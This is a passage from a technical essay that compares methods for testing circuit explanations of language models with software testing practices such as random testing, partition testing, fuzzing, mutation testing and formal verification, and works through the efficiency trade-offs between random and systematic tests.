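| Explaining answers on a stated set of inputs | Each answer, including the mistakes | Individually scored inputs, and causal scrubbing for the roles |
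| Editing the model or switching off a behaviour | What the model does after the change | Knockouts of the affected parts, then greedy search |
| Ruling out a rare harmful behaviour | The worst input | Optimised search, and certificates where possible |

An investigation into a single incident needs less coverage than any of these, because the explanation only has to identify what drove the model's action in one transcript. The most relevant test is to change that factor and see whether the action changes.

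For the last use in the table, no current test can give a guarantee for a large language model. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

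## Comparison with software testing and red-teaming

Software engineers also have to decide how much a passed test is worth, and they have compared random tests with more deliberate ones since at least the 1980s. Most circuit tests have a close counterpart in their work:

| Software practice | What the tester does | Closest circuit test |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Runs the program on randomly drawn inputs | Random inputs and random removed sets |
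| Partition testing | Divides the inputs into kinds and tries each kind | Removing one class of heads at a time |
| Property-based testing | States a general rule and checks it on many generated cases | Causal scrubbing |
| Feedback-guided fuzzing | Keeps altering inputs, building on the most promising ones | Greedy and gradient search |
| Penetration testing and red-teaming | Tries to break the system by any permitted means | A person or AI agent looking for counterexamples |
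| Formal verification | Proves that a property holds for all inputs | Certificates |
| Mutation testing | Plants faults to see whether the tests notice | Deliberately damaged circuits |

### How close the matches are

In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule instead of individual test cases. With a tool such as QuickCheck, the rule might be that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. The tool then generates random lists and reports any that break the rule. Redwood Research wanted an equivalent for interpretability. In its method, causal scrubbing, the rule is that the swaps a hypothesis permits leave the model's performance unchanged.

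Causal scrubbing tests an average, so a single case can't refute a hypothesis. One list that changes when reversed twice proves that the program has a bug, but one scrubbed run with a high loss proves little, because lower losses in other runs may offset it. QuickCheck can also simplify a failing case, for instance by shortening the list while the failure persists. A researcher with a poor scrubbing score could do something similar by undoing groups of swaps until only the harmful ones remain. Redwood's separate scores for the query, key and value of the induction heads served much the same purpose.

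A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs, usually to make it crash. Many fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep any input that reaches new code to alter further. Greedy and gradient searches also build on earlier cases, but they use the size of the failure as feedback, so they have no guidance until a gap appears. A greedy search on the incompleteness score therefore has to start with a guess in the eight-stage network. A search that worked like a fuzzer would keep the removal of head A as a starting point, because it puts the network in a new state even though the answer is still right. It would also keep the other nine single removals, and would reach {A, B} after trying at most 55 sets.

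Kampmann notes in *Local Analysis for Global Inputs* that fuzzing can't uncover faults that require carefully engineered inputs. Symbolic testing, which works out from the code what input would reach a given point, can find such faults but scales badly, so Kampmann proposes combining the two. Wang and colleagues did something like symbolic testing by hand when they used their explanation to design sentences in which both names occur twice, which random draws from their 15 original templates would never have produced.

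Penetration testers try to break into a computer system with its owner's permission. Red-teaming is a broader term that also covers attempts to make an AI model misbehave. Someone red-teaming a circuit hypothesis attacks the explanation, and succeeds by finding a case on which the circuit and the model disagree. The prompt edits by Karvonen and colleagues test explanations of behaviour in a similar way.

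In mutation testing, an engineer makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, such as changing a plus sign to a minus, and counts how many the tests catch. The equivalent for circuits is to leave out one head at a time from an accepted circuit and check whether a test detects the omission. For the 26-head circuit, repeating the 12-minute greedy search on all 26 altered versions would take about five hours. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* comes closest to this for a single test, since it ran causal scrubbing on hypotheses already known to be right or wrong.

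Some planted faults don't change how a program behaves, so no test can catch them, and engineers try to exclude them from the count. Some of the edge swaps that Geng and colleagues made probably also leave behavior unchanged. Böhme and Paul (2015) point out in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* that tests can catch every planted fault and still miss a real one.

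### Random against systematic tests

In simulations published in 1984, Duran and Ntafos found little difference between drawing test inputs at random and dividing the inputs into kinds and testing each kind, although the second method sounds much better. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) repeated and extended those simulations.

One of the original settings had 25 kinds of input. Each kind had a 2% chance of failing almost always and a 98% chance of failing less than 5% of the time. In one of Hamlet and Taylor's runs, testing each kind once found at least one failure 68% of the time, compared with 58% for 25 random tests. By Duran and Ntafos's figures, 32 random tests would do as well as testing each kind once. The seven extra tests may be worth running, because nobody has to work out what the kinds are. When Hamlet and Taylor varied the settings of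 this model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing each kind.

A simpler case shows why the difference is so small. Suppose there are 50 equally common kinds of input, and failures occur in only one kind, on half of its inputs. The overall failure rate is then 1%. Testing each kind once has a 50% chance of finding a failure, and 50 random tests have a 39% chance. If the overall rate is 0.1%, the chances fall to 5% and 4.9%. With so few tests, both methods will probably miss a rare failure, and making sure to test every kind hardly helps.

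Systematic testing did better when the failures lay in kinds of input that random sampling rarely selects. In one such simulation, it found a failure 71% of the time, compared with 48% for random testing. Hamlet and Taylor conclude that dividing up the inputs helps when the tester already suspects where the failures are. They recommend extra tests for code by the least experienced programmer on a project, for routines that have failed before, and for any routine that makes its author uneasy.

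Circuit researchers also have reasons to suspect particular heads. A head that appears in only some of the circuits found on resampled data deserves extra tests, as does a group of heads that seem to do the same job. This makes knocking out whole classes of heads a good test. Classes chosen only to cover the circuit neatly would probably do little better than random sets.

Hamlet and Taylor also distinguish between looking for failures and gaining confidence. A tester looking for failures should try peculiar inputs, but the results are weak evidence of everyday reliability. Measuring reliability requires inputs that resemble normal use, which seldom cause failures. If a program passes one test for each of 100 kinds of input, a tester can be highly confident only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses. To be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester would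 need about 4.6 million random tests without a failure.

### How much longer a systematic test can take

Böhme and Paul asked how slow a systematic test can be before random testing overtakes it. In their model, the inputs fall into classes, and either every input in a class fails or none does. A random test takes one unit of time but may land in a class that has already been tested. A systematic test takes *c* units and always reaches a new class. They measure progress by *x*, the share of all inputs in classes tested at least once.

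With 100 classes of equal size and *c* = 2, random testing covers 55% of the inputs in 80 units of time, while systematic testing covers 40%. After 160 units, both have covered about 80%. From then on, systematic testing covers more, because most random tests fall in classes that have already been tested.

With many equal classes, random testing needs about −ln(1 − *x*) tests per class to reach a share *x*, and systematic testing needs *x* tests per class, each *c* times as long. The two therefore break even when

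*c* = −ln(1 − *x*) / *x*.

For classes of any size, Böhme and Paul prove that random testing is faster on average once *c* exceeds roughly

1 / (e*x*(1 − *x*)), where e ≈ 2.718.

| Share of inputs to cover | Break-even *c*, equal classes | Upper limit on *c*, any classes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |

If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the aim is to cover 90% of inputs, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds to be more efficient. In simulations with four patterns of class sizes, the break-even point for 99% coverage never exceeded 7 times the duration of a random test. The limit of 37 times applies when one class contains about 97% of the inputs and many tiny classes share the rest, which could easily be true of a circuit that treats nearly all sentences alike.

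In the earlier compute estimates, a 320-step gradient search took 960 forward passes per sentence, whereas scoring the circuit on one random input takes two. So *c* = 480, which is far above these limits. Even if every search reached a new class of cases, random tests would cover 99% of the cases sooner.

But coverage is the wrong aim when looking for a rare gap, as the eight-stage network shows. Its 1,024 removed sets fall into three classes: those where the circuit and the model both fail, those where both succeed, and {A, B}, the only set where they disagree.

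A single random draw will almost certainly land in the first class, which gives 99.6% coverage by Böhme and Paul's measure but doesn't expose the gap. Random sampling takes 1,024 draws on average to find {A, B}. A systematic tester who tried one set from each class, in random order, would need two on average, so they could spend up to 512 times as long on each set before random sampling became faster.

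The simulations showed the same effect. When most classes were tiny and failures were more likely in the small ones, 10,000 random tests found fewer than three of 20 errors. Systematic testing could find as many errors in the same total time even if each test took 100 times as long as a random one.

The classes are hard to know, because anyone who could sort the removed sets into these three groups would already know about the gap. Hamlet and Taylor make a similar point about software. Some way of dividing the inputs would always expose every fault, but it is as unknown as the faults. Real systematic methods test some classes twice and miss others, so they need to be even faster than the limits suggest.

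Böhme and Paul recommend starting with random tests and switching when the expected wait for a new class exceeds *c*. If the classes are equal and *c* is 5, the switch comes after random tests have found 80% of the classes. This is also a reason to run the random circuit tests before the searches.

### Why passing tests can't show that there are no bugs

Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known remark about software testing, that it can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. It is usually cited to *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). His reason, given in *Structured programming*, is that a program has far too many possible inputs for a sample to establish that it is correct. He concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

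Likewise, one counterexample proves that a circuit and its model can disagree, while a million matching outputs show only that disagreement is rare on inputs like those sampled. A verifier proves a certificate from the neural network's weights, which take the place of a program's text. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) similarly wants explanations of networks that never rely on sampled behaviour, even for a single component.

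*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra himself acknowledged exceptions to his remark. If a program has a limited number of inputs, testing them all proves that it is correct. Some circuit hypotheses cover few enough inputs to do this. By the earlier estimates, running both the circuit and the model on the 297,000 indirect object sentences with a fixed place and object would take less than four minutes. This would show whether they agree on those sentences, but only under one ablation.

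### Where the comparison fails

To run millions of tests, a software engineer needs an automatic way to tell right answers from wrong ones, called an oracle. Hamlet and Taylor write that most programs have none. A program that replaces an older system is an exception, because the tester can compare the two. A tester of printer software compared its pages by eye with samples from similar printers. Differential testing means running two programs that should agree and looking for differences.

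A circuit test always has such a reference, because the full model supplies the expected output. This makes large samples much more practical. The 4.6 million tests that would be out of reach for most software take 9.2 million forward passes, or about an hour for GPT-2 small on the processor assumed earlier. However, the model is a reference only for outputs. It provides no correct label for checking a hypothesis that a head detects repeated names.

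Ablation has no real equivalent in ordinary testing, where the engineer runs the same program that users will run. A circuit test has to overwrite parts of the network to isolate the rest. As Redwood Research points out, zero and mean ablation therefore evaluate a slightly different model from the one the hypothesis describes. Mutation testing also alters the program, but the engineer does this to judge the tests and then discards the altered copies. In a circuit test, the result comes from the altered network, so the alteration may have caused a failure.

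A software bug is a breach of a specification, which often comes from a customer or a published standard. In circuit research, the person who proposes the circuit also writes the specification, by choosing the inputs, the ablation and the tolerance. Whether a missing backup head counts as a fault therefore depends on the scope that person chose. Hamlet and Taylor's formulas treat every test as a success or a failure, but a circuit's output usually differs slightly from the model's, so its failure rate also depends on how large a difference the researcher tolerates.

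Random testing also measures reliability only if the tests resemble normal use. Test sentences can do so, at least roughly, but tests that remove random sets of heads can't, because nobody uses a language model with half of a circuit's heads missing. If 1% of these random sets reveal a gap, that shows how easily random sampling finds it, but doesn't predict how often users will encounter it.

Red-teaming has a related limitation in both software and circuit research. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul exclude searches for a single failing input from their analysis, partly because such a search gives no degree of confidence when it finds nothing. If 3,000 random inputs produce no failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1%. A red team that tries 3,000 attacks without success can't bound the failure rate this way, because it chose the attacks and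 may have overlooked the one kind that works.

Researchers can test how good a red team is by planting faults. If the team notices nine of ten parts deliberately left out of a well-tested circuit, its failure to break the complete circuit is stronger evidence for that circuit than if it notices only two. But real omissions may be harder to find than planted ones, because researchers can plant only the kinds of fault that people already know about.
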